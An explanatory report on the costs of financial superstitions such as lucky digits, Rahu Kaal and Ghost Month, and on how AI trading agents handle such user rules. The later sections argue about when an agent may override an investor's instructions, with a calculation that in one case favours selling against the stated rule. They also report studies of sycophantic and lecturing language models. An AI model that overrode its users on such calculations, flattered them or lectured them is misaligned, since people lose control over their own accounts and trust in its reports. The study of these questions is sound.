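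*Superstitious Behavior In Financial Decision-Making* (Wright, 2016) found a different result in Sydney, using sales and rents from 2000 to mid-2014. Sale prices were no higher for addresses with an 8 and no lower for those with a 4. But in areas with many Asian migrants, tenants paid more rent for an address with an 8.

Tenants can't resell the home, so they have no financial reason to pay for a lucky address. Wright concluded that luck has value as an amenity, like a balcony or a view, and not as an investment. An agent searching for a flat to rent could treat a wish for an 8 the same way. If it would help a tenant pay $10 a week more for a balcony, it would be odd for it to override their choice to pay the same for a number they like.

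Sydney's sale prices showed no effect, which is still puzzling. A landlord who can charge more rent for a home with the number 8 should be willing to pay more to buy it, and competition among landlords should raise its price. Perhaps the extra rent was too small to show up in sale prices, or most buyers in those areas didn't care about the number. Either way, buyers in Sydney who wanted an 8 apparently didn't have to pay extra for it.

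### When the next buyer believes in luck

In Singapore, home buyers who know about the lucky-number superstition but don't believe in it may still pay more for a lucky address, NUS reports. According to Chicago Booth, this is because they can expect to sell it for more later if other people still believe in the superstition then.

Whether a lucky number makes financial sense depends mostly on what the buyer pays for it. If a developer charges the same for every floor, as in Chengdu, a buyer with no other preference should choose the floor ending in 8. The number adds nothing to the price, later buyers will probably pay more for it, and the flat may also sell faster if the owner has to leave in a hurry.

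A buyer who pays the full premium is in a weaker position. Suppose a home is worth $1 million with an ordinary number, and a very lucky address adds 1.9 percent, or $19,000. The buyer stays for ten years, during which house prices rise by 2 percent a year and money invested elsewhere would earn 4 percent. If the premium is still 1.9 percent when the buyer sells, it brings in about $23,200, but the $19,000 would have grown to about $28,100 elsewhere. The lucky address has cost the buyer nearly $5,000, even though the next buyer paid the same percentage premium.

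A sceptic may get a better bargain by buying a home that everyone else avoids. With the same assumptions, a buyer who gets a 1.3 percent discount on a home with a very unlucky address saves $13,000 at the start. After ten years that money has grown to about $19,200. The owner then has to give the next buyer a discount of about $15,800, leaving a gain of roughly $3,400. The gain disappears if the discount rises above about 1.6 percent, or if the home takes so long to sell that the owner has to cut the price further.

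For a buyer who doesn't believe in lucky numbers, paying for one generally makes financial sense only if it is underpriced or its premium is likely to grow. *Do Property Superstitions Really Affect Profits?*, an analysis of 26 years of Singapore sales by the property website Stacked Homes, found that "auspicious" homes tended to make smaller gains on resale than "inauspicious" ones. This is weaker evidence than the academic studies, but the smaller gains are what one would expect if buyers of lucky homes had already paid for the luck.

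Speculation can also sustain a premium after many people have stopped believing in the number. A buyer who doesn't think 8 is lucky may still pay extra for it if they expect the next buyer to do the same. Such a premium could disappear quickly once buyers doubt that others will pay it, and the last buyer would lose the extra money they paid. Nobody knows whether this is why the premium for lucky codes vanished in Taiwan after 2008.

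An investor in Taiwan who avoided listing codes with a 4 because later buyers would dislike them had a fairly good reason in 2000 but a poor one in 2012. Resale doesn't justify the price rule, because a listing code or house number passes to the next owner, but a share's buyer can't see whether the seller paid $20.38 or $20.41 for it.

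## What waiting for an auspicious time costs

Nobody can resell an auspicious hour, so waiting for one makes money only if trades at auspicious times turn out better than other trades. In one Chinese market, trades at those times did turn out better, but not because of the hour.

### Lucky hours on a lending platform

Peer-to-peer lending platforms let individuals lend money to strangers online. *Luck in the Marketplace* (Gao, Perroni and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Chinese lenders on one such platform timed their bids by the "lucky hours" in the farmer's calendar, another name for the almanac. Loans funded in lucky hours performed better than others, but only because the platform listed higher-rated loans at those times.

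Gao and colleagues explain this as screening, which means designing offers so that different customers choose different ones. In their account, very cautious lenders care more than others about both real safety and luck. Suppose a cautious lender values a safe loan at $6 more than a risky one, and a lucky hour at another $3. A bolder lender values these at $2 and $1. If the platform lists its safe loan in the lucky hour, the cautious lender takes it and gets $9 of extra value. If it lists the safe loan at an ordinary hour and the risky one in the lucky hour, the cautious lender gets $6 and the bolder one $1, for a total of $7. The platform can keep part of the extra $2, for example by paying less interest.

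The arrangement also helps the belief last. Gao and colleagues assume that lenders learn more from bad news than from good. Safe loans rarely default, so people who lend in lucky hours rarely get the bad news that would make them doubt the calendar.

An agent that sorted past loans by funding time would find that those funded in lucky hours did better, and might recommend lucky hours even to people who don't follow them. To avoid this mistake, it would have to compare loans with the same rating. A lender who had noticed the pattern in their own records and credited the hour would think a warning that the hour makes no difference was false. The agent could more accurately explain that lucky-hour loans are safer because of their ratings, and that the lender can choose by rating at any hour.

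An agent told to follow the calendar would get safer loans, but it should check that the interest on them is still fair. An agent told to ignore the calendar should still look at loans listed in lucky hours, since many of the safest ones are there. The worst choice would be to avoid those hours to correct a superstition, because that would leave the lender with riskier loans.

### Ninety minutes a day in Mumbai

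A stock exchange offers the same shares all day, but believers could still affect prices by not trading during Rahu Kaal. Kadiyala (2019), in *Liquidity and Price Discovery When Some Participants are Irrational*, looked for this effect on the National Stock Exchange of India. The data covered trades in 1,304 stocks between 2004 and 2010, and Kadiyala used the Rahu Kaal times for Mumbai, where the exchange is.

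| Average per share | Before Rahu Kaal | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of period (minutes) | 199 | 77 | 137 |
| Trades per minute | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Price impact of 1,000 shares (rupees) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| How well the price predicted the day's close (1 is best) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Trading slowed during Rahu Kaal, and each purchase or sale moved the price further. Kadiyala calls the results tentative. One reason for caution is that stock markets are usually busiest near the opening and the close, so a period that often falls in the middle of the day would look quiet anyway. A better test would compare 10:30 to noon on Fridays, which is Rahu Kaal, with the same hours on Thursdays, which are not.

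The price-impact figure also tends to be higher for short periods. In a quarter of the time, people trade about a quarter as many shares, but the price typically moves about half as far. Length can't fully explain the difference, though. When Rahu Kaal fell in the morning, it lasted 69 minutes and the period before it lasted 66, yet the price impact was still one and a half times as large during Rahu Kaal.

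Larger companies were much less affected. In the Nifty 50, India's main index of large companies, trades per minute fell from 54 to 40, a steeper drop than among smaller companies. But the price impact stayed near zero, and prices predicted closing prices no worse than at other times. Foreign institutions do close to half of the trading in the index, and presumably most of them don't follow the *panchang*.

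If Kadiyala is right, an investor who waits until noon avoids the thin trading that other believers cause by waiting. An agent that ignored the investor's rule and bought a small company's shares at 10:45 might pay slightly more than one that followed it. The hour would hardly matter for a large company's shares.

### New moons and Diwali

Many Indian investors also consider the day of the new moon inauspicious. *New moon day anomaly* (Modekurti, Ghalke and Kakani, 2020) studied 33 years of returns on two Indian exchanges, one dominated by local investors and the other by large institutions. The later paper, *New Moon Day Anomalies of Amavasya and Muhurat Trading*, reports significantly negative returns when the new moon fell on a Friday. The results were stronger among small companies and on the Bombay Stock Exchange, where individuals do more of the trading. Trading on the pattern earned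 more than holding shares.

It makes sense that the effect would be larger where believers are more common, but it appears only on Fridays, which is a reason for caution. Only about 58 new moons fall on a Friday in 33 years. If researchers test each of five weekdays separately, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent significance test by luck (1 − 0.95⁵). If prices do drop on those Fridays and then recover, waiting helps sellers but makes buyers pay more.

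Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, also falls on a new moon, yet investors regard it as one of the best days of the year to buy. Indian exchanges hold a short session that day, called *Muhurat* trading, and many people believe shares bought then bring prosperity in the year ahead. The 2026 session ran for 70 minutes on the afternoon of 8 November, according to IANS's *Sensex rises 250 points, Nifty up 40 as Muhurat trading begins* (2026).

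The average gain per session is small. Value Research's *Diwali Muhurat* puts it at 0.3 percent, or $30 on $10,000, over 43 years for the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies. The index fell in 12 of the 43 sessions and on 28 of the days after them. Still, 0.3 percent is unusually large for one session, since an index that grows 12 percent a year gains only about 0.05 percent on an average trading day.

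But only people who already own shares when the session opens earn the full 0.3 percent. Someone who buys during the session earns only the part of the gain that comes after the purchase. The market had risen in eight of the last ten sessions, according to the Free Press Journal (Yadav, *Muhurat Trading 2026*, 2026), and in 2026 the Sensex opened about 250 points up. It closed 28.62 points down, a loss of 0.04 percent for the session, according to Business Today's *Muhurat Trading 2026* (2026). An investor who put $10,000 into the index at the opening bell would have lost about $34 by the close.

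### Companies that list on unlucky days

Chen (2020), in *Superstition and IPO Initial Return*, studied 1,799 companies that listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges between 1996 and 2012. Chen counted a day as unlucky if the almanac listed no suitable activities for it. Newly listed Chinese shares usually rise on their first day, by a median of 67.1 percent after adjusting for the rest of the market. On unlucky days the gain was 6.3 percentage points smaller.

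The regulator largely decided when each company listed, and companies did not avoid unlucky days, so the likely cause is superstition among investors rather than managers. Companies that listed on unlucky days also did not report worse results afterwards. Chen tested three sets of fake unlucky days, including random ones and the same dates a month later, and none had a significant effect.

At the median gain, a share offered at 10 yuan would end its first day at 16.71 yuan. If the gain were 6.3 percentage points lower, the share would end the day at 16.08 yuan, nearly 4 percent less. People who had received shares at the offer price and wanted to sell them immediately therefore had a financial reason to prefer a lucky day, while anyone buying from them had a reason to prefer an unlucky one.

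Chen found no significant difference in returns over one, two or three years, and concluded that investors gradually corrected the mispricing. But share prices vary so much over three years that a 4 percent difference is hard to detect, so the correction may have been incomplete. Still, an investor who plans to hold a company's shares for years has little reason to care whether its first day was auspicious according to the almanac.

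### Patterns that are missing or have faded

Other studies looked for calendar effects across whole markets. *Lunar calendar effect* (Liu, 2013) used data mining on ten East Asian stock markets from 1995 to 2004, and found that the farmer's calendar helped predict returns when added to market information. But data mining searches through many possible patterns, so it can easily find some that won't last. *Market Behavior in "Lucky" Days*, by Jian Zhang and co-authors, tested a lucky-day pattern on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and did not find it there.

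Shares tend to earn higher returns around the Chinese Lunar New Year, which Teng and Yang (2018) attributed partly to good mood. The effect weakened as foreign investors became more active, which fits the weak effect of Rahu Kaal on India's largest companies.

The evidence for Western superstitions is no stronger. In 1987 Robert Kolb and Ricardo Rodriguez reported that American shares did worse on Friday the 13th than on other Fridays. Edward Dyl and Edwin Maberly disputed this a year later in "The Anomaly That Isn't There". In 1999 Andrew Coutts found no sign of the effect in London share prices from 1935 to 1994. Even the Taiwanese futures traders who favoured prices ending in 8 showed no preference for trading on the 8th of the month over the 4th.

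An agent can therefore tell an investor with fair confidence that buying at an auspicious hour is unlikely to raise their returns. The investor may then want to know how much they lose by waiting for that hour.

### What a day's delay costs

Suppose shares earn 5 percent a year more than cash, on average. With about 250 trading days in a year, each trading day of waiting costs 0.02 percent, or $2 on a $10,000 investment. Waiting ten trading days costs $20, and waiting through a 90-minute Rahu Kaal costs less than 50 cents. Avoiding a whole lunar month, with about 21 trading days, costs about $42.

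The investor pays this cost only once for each sum, because it stops when they buy. Someone who adds $200 a month and waits a day each time loses about four cents a month.

These are averages, and any particular wait can turn out very differently. A share index often moves 1 percent in a day, or $100 on $10,000, and a gain or loss of around $300 over ten days is ordinary. IANS reported that the Nifty rose more than 8 percent in the week before Diwali in 2026. An investor who kept $10,000 in cash that week to buy at the auspicious session missed a gain of more than $800. If the market had fallen 8 percent instead, waiting would have saved the investor $800.

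An agent that reports the cost of the hour rule should include delays that saved money as well as those that lost it. When the investor is deciding whether to set the rule, $20 for ten days is a better guide than what happened last Diwali, since the agent can't predict, even with the almanac, which weeks will be like that one.

The hour rule costs more if the investor also keeps the price rule. In the earlier example, the order at $20.38 had a 50 percent chance of filling, and waiting cost $8.50 on average for 100 shares. Suppose that chance covers a full American trading day of six and a half hours, but the auspicious period lasts only two. If an unfilled order is equally likely to fill at any moment of the day, its chance of filling within the period is about 19 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the average cost rises to $15.60.

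It also costs more to avoid owning shares at a bad time than to avoid buying them. An investor who wants to hold only cash on new-moon days would have to sell and buy back about 12 times a year. The missed returns come to only $24, but if each sale and each purchase costs 5 basis points, trading adds $120, and the investor may also owe tax on the gains. An instruction to "trade only at auspicious times" doesn't require selling shares before a bad day, so an agent shouldn't assume that the investor wants to.

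### Buying when everyone else does

An investor who waits a few hours loses almost nothing in missed returns, but may get a worse price if many others are waiting for the same moment. Kadiyala expected believers to return after Rahu Kaal with orders they had been holding back, which would let patient traders charge them more. Trades per minute were slightly lower after Rahu Kaal than before it, so there was no obvious rush.

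AI agents that follow the same calendar could all send their orders in the first second after noon, whereas people return to their screens over several minutes or hours. If 10,000 customers each told an agent to buy $200 of the same small company's stock, the agents would try to buy $2 million of it at once. If that pushed the price up by half a percent, each customer would pay an extra dollar, compared with the four cents each would lose by waiting a whole day.

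Other traders could also prepare for the rush, because almanacs are public. Someone could buy the shares at 11:55 and sell them to the agents at noon. This wouldn't be worth doing to one investor with $10,000, but it could be to thousands. The new-moon strategy shows that researchers have already looked for ways to profit from believers' habits. The lending platform could also increase its profits by planning its listings around those habits.

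An agent can reduce both costs without breaking the rule. The Chinese almanac's periods last two hours, so the agent could choose a random minute within a good one. After Rahu Kaal ends, it could wait a little longer before buying. It could also set a price limit, though the order may then have to wait for another day. But an investor who insists on one exact minute has to either accept the price available then or set a limit and risk getting no shares.

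### Sales that can't wait

If shares earn more than cash on average, an investor who sells a day late gains an average of $2 on $10,000. But the delay can still hurt an investor who has borrowed money or needs cash by a certain date.

Suppose an investor puts in $10,000, borrows another $10,000 from a broker, and buys $20,000 of shares. The broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 30 percent of the shares' value. On a Friday morning the shares fall 30 percent, to $14,000. Subtracting the loan leaves the investor a stake of $4,000, just under 29 percent, so the broker issues a margin call, a demand to restore the stake to the minimum. Selling about $670 of shares to repay part of the loan would be enough.

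It is 10:45, and the hour rule forbids selling until noon. If the shares fall another 10 percent in the meantime, they will be worth $12,600 and the investor's stake will be $2,600. The investor would then have to sell more than $3,900 of shares to satisfy the broker. Brokers generally have the right to sell a customer's shares without waiting for an answer, so the broker may sell during Rahu Kaal anyway, in a larger quantity and at a worse price.

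An agent could avoid the problem by advising an investor with the hour rule to keep some cash in reserve or not to borrow. A $200 deposit at 10:45 would also have met the margin call, and the investor might not count a deposit as trading. If they do, the agent needs to know before they borrow. The same applies to an investor who must pay for a house on Monday, or who owns an option that expires worthless at Friday's close.

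A crash doesn't always make the rule dangerous, though. An investor who has no debts and won't need the money for ten years doesn't have to sell on a bad morning, and may regret doing so. For that investor, a ban on selling for an hour and a quarter could prevent a panicked sale. The agent should look at the investor's debts and deadlines as well as the share price before it presses for an exception.

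### Fewer deaths in Ghost Month

Avoiding an inauspicious period can also change the real risks people face. In Taiwan, the seventh lunar month is Ghost Month, when tradition holds that ghosts roam among the living and cause accidents. Believers try not to swim, travel, go out after dark, marry or have surgery during the month. About two thirds of Taiwanese people say they believe, at least somewhat, that ghosts wander if nobody worships them.

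Halla, Liu and Liu (2019), in *The Effect of Superstition on Health*, used official records to study people's health during Ghost Month. The month falls on different dates in the ordinary calendar each year. Between 1980 and 2000, for example, 27 July fell within it only in 1995. The researchers could therefore compare the same dates in different years to separate the effect of Ghost Month from the effect of summer.

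Deaths fell by about 4 percent during Ghost Month, or about 316 a year, and did not rise just before or after it. Accidental deaths fell by about 8 percent, and by more among younger people, who were less likely to drown or die in traffic. Fewer people over 60 died of heart disease and strokes, perhaps because older people were less active and under less stress. An agent that correctly told believers there were no ghosts and booked them beach holidays during Ghost Month might have put some of them in more danger.

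By contrast, hospital admissions for surgery fell by 9 percent, and by up to 20 percent for conditions that could wait. Admissions rose shortly before and after the month, which suggests that people mostly moved their operations rather than cancelling them. Halla and colleagues found some evidence that this rescheduling harmed patients' health.

Couples avoided the month even more. Weddings fell from an average of 283 a day in the surrounding weeks to 29. Halla and colleagues thought postponing a wedding had no effect on anyone's welfare. An agent that manages someone's diary could move a wedding out of Ghost Month without comment, but before moving an operation it should ask the surgeon how long the patient can safely wait.

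## Can an AI agent tell which preferences are mistakes?

An agent can use market prices to estimate what a rule costs, but to know whether the rule is a mistake, it also has to know what the investor wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent can't work this out just by watching what the investor does, however long it watches.

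### One order, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function is what the person wants, written as a score for each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's false beliefs, biases and slips. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together.

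Suppose an agent has watched an investor place 200 orders, and every price ended in 8. At least four kinds of investor would have placed the same orders:

| What the investor wants | How the investor gets from wants to orders |
|---|---|
| Profit | Reasons well, but believes that prices ending in 8 earn more |
| Prices ending in 8 | Makes no mistakes |
| Nothing in particular | Types an 8 out of habit |
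| Prices that don't end in 8 | Gets everything exactly backwards |

An agent that follows idealized preferences would correct the investor who wants profit and leave alone the one who wants 8s, but it can't tell from their orders which is which. The other two investors sound absurd, but the orders don't rule them out either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into the observed behaviour.

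Seeing more orders wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would respond to a warning. If the investor drops the rule on hearing that the digit has no effect on profits, the natural explanation is that they wanted profit all along, but they could also have wanted 8s until somebody mentioned profits.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't pick out the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. "The investor wants to do exactly what they do" is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer, because it would have to include which mistakes this investor makes and how large they are, although Armstrong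 and Mindermann argued for this without proving it. An agent that preferred simple explanations could easily conclude that the investor never makes mistakes.

Learning from behaviour can still be useful despite these results. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The method assumes that people choose routes fairly sensibly, which is usually close enough to the truth. A trading agent that assumed its investor chose sensibly would conclude that the investor wants 8s.

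*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that if a model leaves out something that affected people's choices, its estimate of what they want can also reflect their beliefs and constraints. A false belief about 8s would then look like a taste for 8s. The agent might predict the investor's next order perfectly and still be wrong about why the investor placed it.

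### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which are assumptions not learned from observation about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

They give an example from poker in which Alice calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money, and think from the cards that his hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his hand is strong. Her call is the same either way, but an observer who could see how she decided would learn whether she had looked at the cards or at Bob.

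An agent can't observe an investor's reasons for following a rule, but it can ask whether they would keep the rule if it earned nothing. The answer shows whether the investor values the rule itself or mistakenly believes it makes money, but only if the agent assumes that people mostly mean what they say, and that someone who drops a rule after learning a fact had been relying on that fact being false. Without those assumptions, either explanation could still fit the answer.

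Few people would dispute those two assumptions, but others are less neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite work from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. Two developers with the same trading records could disagree about whether the hour rule is an act of piety or a mistake.

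Developers could also train an agent on cases where they know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robot tasks, and the system learned to recognize goals even from very poor attempts to reach them. The method requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as that in the training data. If a broker trained an agent on customers who had explained their price rules, and most of them hoped for profit, the agent would probably guess that an investor who keeps such a rule for a grandmother also hopes for profit.

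Learning about people's mistakes is also dangerous because a company can use that knowledge against them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated systems that recommend videos. Users finished about 77 percent of the videos when the system had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses, but only 46 percent when it always chose the video they would like best. Yet the first system left users worse off than if they had done something else, at about −2.4 on a scale where that alternative was zero, while the second left them at about +3. These numbers depend on the simulation's design, which gave no value to videos that merely exploited a weakness. Still, a broker that knew which customers couldn't resist an auspicious minute could easily advertise trades for that minute. It would be safer to store only the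 customer's instruction and any exceptions they have agreed to.

### Written instructions or past choices

An agent often has both a person's written instructions and a record of their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which of these better helps an AI agent predict a person's choices. They analysed results from 267 adults in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose on their behalf. They then made 13 similar choices, which two agents tried to predict. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but one saw the participant's earlier choices and the other saw only the prompt. The agents' picks could affect participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write good prompts.

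| What the agent had to go on | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Choices conveyed preferences better than prompts for 46 percent of the participants, prompts worked better for 28 percent, and the two worked equally well for the remaining 27 percent. As few as two choices could be as informative as a prompt if the problems weren't too easy. The participants' prompts seem to have left out too much. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

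Participants were also bad at knowing which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. So an investor who feels sure their instructions are clear may be wrong.

However, the average difference between the methods was small, and both agents were only 6 to 9 percentage points better than one that knew nothing about the participant. Writing "every price should end in 8" is also much easier than describing an attitude to risk. Past choices would be more useful for details the investor left out, such as how long they usually wait for an 8 before giving up on a share.

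The experiment also can't show which choices were mistakes, because an agent scored a point for predicting whatever the participant chose. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. This is inconsistent under standard theory, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every chance divided by four. Participants who showed more of these patterns were harder to predict, especially from their prompts. An agent that learns from choices will reproduce such a pattern whether or not the person would defend it. Past choices are therefore much less useful for working out someone's idealized preferences than for following their actual ones.

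Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the prompt and the choices, and checked which prediction it matched when the first two agents disagreed. It matched the prompt-based prediction 67 percent of the time with Claude, but 49 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So if an investor states the price rule in the prompt but has often abandoned it, whether the agent follows the rule could depend on the model.

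### When a disobedient agent does better

Suppose a share is on offer at $20.41 and an investor tells the agent to bid $20.83. The prices on the investor's last 50 orders all ended in 8, so the investor almost certainly meant $20.38. An agent that obeyed would buy at once for $20.41, which doesn't end in 8.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this kind of case. A person gives a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system) a series of orders. Each possible action has several features, such as its price and speed, and the person gives each feature a weight. The robot doesn't know the weights, but it can estimate them from the orders and then choose the action that scores best. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always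 obeys. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own ends, this robot eventually does better. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can gain in the end, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

This supports correcting the typing error but does little to support overriding the price rule. The model assumes that people make random mistakes, and that they make serious ones less often than minor ones. But an investor who falsely believes that 8s earn more makes the same mistake in every order. A robot that expected random mistakes would infer from 50 prices ending in 8 that the investor wants 8s, and would then follow the rule more faithfully than the investor does.

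The advantage can also disappear if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed a little too often but still did better than the obedient one.

Suppose an investor wants to buy a share at $20.48 because the price ends in 8, although another seller is asking $20.41. If a trading agent considers only cost, speed and risk, and assumes that everyone prefers to pay less, no weighting of those factors makes this order the best one. The agent would refuse the order however many times the investor repeated it. Its developers could avoid this by including the last digit of the price as something an investor might care about, even if most investors don't.

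Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. After each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. With their preferred estimation method, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Likewise, an agent that can't explain an investor's orders should suspect that its own model is incomplete before it suspects that the investor is mistaken.

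Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a condition in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that when a person doesn't reason perfectly, a robot will stay under that person's supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what the person wants, because a robot that acts on a single best guess has no reason to check it with anyone.

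### A rule for obeying, overriding or asking

A simple calculation can help an agent decide what to do when it is unsure. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the instruction is a mistake by the investor's own lights.
- *L* is the loss if the agent obeys a mistaken instruction.
- *V* is the loss if the agent overrides something the investor really wants.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and any delay.

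If *p* is the probability that an instruction is a mistake, *L* is the loss from obeying a mistaken instruction, and *V* is the loss from overriding a real preference, then the expected loss is *pL* from obeying and (1 − *p*)*V* from overriding. Overriding is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *V*/(*L* + *V*). The agent has to be more than 50 percent sure that the instruction is a mistake if *L* and *V* are equal, and more than 80 percent sure if *V* is four times *L*. Asking is best when the loss from asking, *c*, is smaller than both expected losses, assuming that the answer settles the matter.

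Suppose an investor with the price rule orders five shares at $20.38. At the earlier estimate of $8.50 per 100 shares, waiting costs about 43 cents on average, so *L* is $0.43. Suppose also that an investor who really wants the 8 values it at $2, and that the agent thinks there is an even chance that the rule is a mistake. On average, obeying then costs 21 cents and overriding costs $1. If the investor's time is worth $30 an hour, a question that takes 30 seconds costs 25 cents, so the agent should obey without asking.

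The answer changes if the investor will place 200 such orders over the year. Obeying the rule on all of them would cost $42.50 on average, but the agent needs to ask about it only once, when the investor sets the rule, and asking still costs 25 cents.

Obeying the calendar can be expensive. Suppose the investor owns rights to buy new shares at a discount. Someone will pay $2,000 for the rights today, but they expire worthless tonight, and the calendar forbids trading all day. The agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the investor never considered such a case and would want an exception. Otherwise the investor is devout, and the agent guesses that they would mind a forbidden trade as much as losing $5,000. The expected loss is $1,600 from obeying (80 percent of $2,000) and the equivalent of $1,000 from overriding (20 percent of $5,000). Phoning the investor is better than either,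 even if the call wakes them and annoys them as much as losing $50.

If nobody answers the phone, selling the rights is the better choice on these figures, and the agent would have to tell the investor what it had done, because hiding it would be deceptive. But if *V* is more than $8,000 instead of $5,000, the agent should let the rights expire. The decision therefore depends on *V*, the number the agent is least able to estimate. Some investors wouldn't break the observance for any sum of money. For them *V* has no upper limit, and overriding can't be the better choice unless the agent is certain that the instruction is a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command have this kind of absolute priority over a robot's other tasks.

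### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation needs a value for *p*. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent can't infer this value from behaviour alone, so it has to come partly from the developers' assumptions. If they think almanacs are silly, they may build an agent that starts with a high *p* for every calendar rule, and the calculation will make its overrides look well founded.

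The investor's answer may also not help, in which case the agent has to obey or override, whichever costs less. If the chance of this is *a*, asking is worthwhile only if *c* is less than (1 − *a*) times that smaller cost. In the expensive case, the agent should still be willing to spend up to $700 on asking even if three in ten answers were useless.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't compare two options, such as a religious duty and a sum of money. If forced to choose, an investor may pick one today and the other next week without being confused. An agent that read this as irrationality would raise *p* when it should have let the investor say that they can't compare the options.

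*V* should also include the investor's loss of some control over the account and the need to check future trades more carefully. In the cheap case, adding $1 for this would raise the average cost of overriding from $1 to $1.50, because the extra $1 applies only when the wish was real. If people mind losing control even when the agent was right about the mistake, the average cost rises to $2.

Finally, the agent may have a better option than any of the three, which is to follow the rule but remove most of its cost. For example, it could watch an order and cancel it when bad news arrives. *L* then becomes very small, so it hardly matters whether the rule is a mistake.

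### How current models treat odd preferences

An agent can use this calculation well only if it describes the facts honestly and leaves the decision to the investor. Research suggests that current language models often agree too readily with users and sometimes push them too hard. Most of this research concerns chatbots that give advice, so agents that place orders may behave differently.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects several measurements of sycophancy, or excessive agreement. In one study, models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In others, they agreed with users' false claims 63.7 percent of the time on average, and changed their answers to match the user's in 58.2 percent of cases. However, models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases, according to *A Rational Analysis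 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026).

Wording also affects whether a model agrees with a user. *SWAY* (2026) describes experiments in which models agreed much more with statements than with questions, and more still when the user wrote in the first person. An investor who writes "I only buy at prices ending in 8 because they do better" is therefore more likely to get agreement than one who asks whether those prices do better. People who give an agent a rule usually write it as a statement.

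An agent does no harm by agreeing to follow the price rule. But if it also agrees that 8s make money, an investor who only wants profit loses the chance to correct that belief. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which agreeable models made people more confident in their own position and made it harder for them to correct misconceptions. Users also tend to rate agreeable answers higher, so a company that trains its models on customers' ratings may make the problem worse.

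Models can also dismiss a belief too bluntly. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to critically evaluate the statement that the number 8 brings wealth. Several answers called it a superstition without scientific support, and one added that the belief may bring comfort. Calling it a superstition is a fair response to that question, but it would be a lecture to an investor who had only asked for a price ending in 8.

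*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an AI model lectured users, acting as a moral arbiter on matters such as spending habits and dating and telling them what they "should" and "must" do. The users often invited this by asking for permission, and many adopted the model's standards as their own. An investor who asks an agent whether it is all right to wait until noon could similarly adopt the agent's view of religion.

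The models' standards may also suit some cultures better than others. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers to survey questions with those of people around the world, and found that the models' values most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models which country to answer for brought them closer to local values in most countries. The models tested are now several generations old, and naming a country is a crude fix for an individual investor, who may not share that country's usual views.

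An agent that drops an investor's rule may not replace it with anything more rational. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) cites experiments in which language models were more sensitive than people to simple nudges, meaning small changes in how someone presents a choice. An agent that ignored the almanac, a rule the investor could at least explain, might buy whichever share a website listed first.

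People also get beliefs about luck from AI models. For *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts about using AI to tell fortunes and interviewed 20 users. About a tenth of the posts concerned wealth. Seventeen of the users noticed that the model tailored its answers to their tone and expectations, and two of the 20 said they expected or welcomed this. The predictions rarely changed what people decided to do, but sometimes changed when they did it. One person delayed leaving a job, and another suspended investments.

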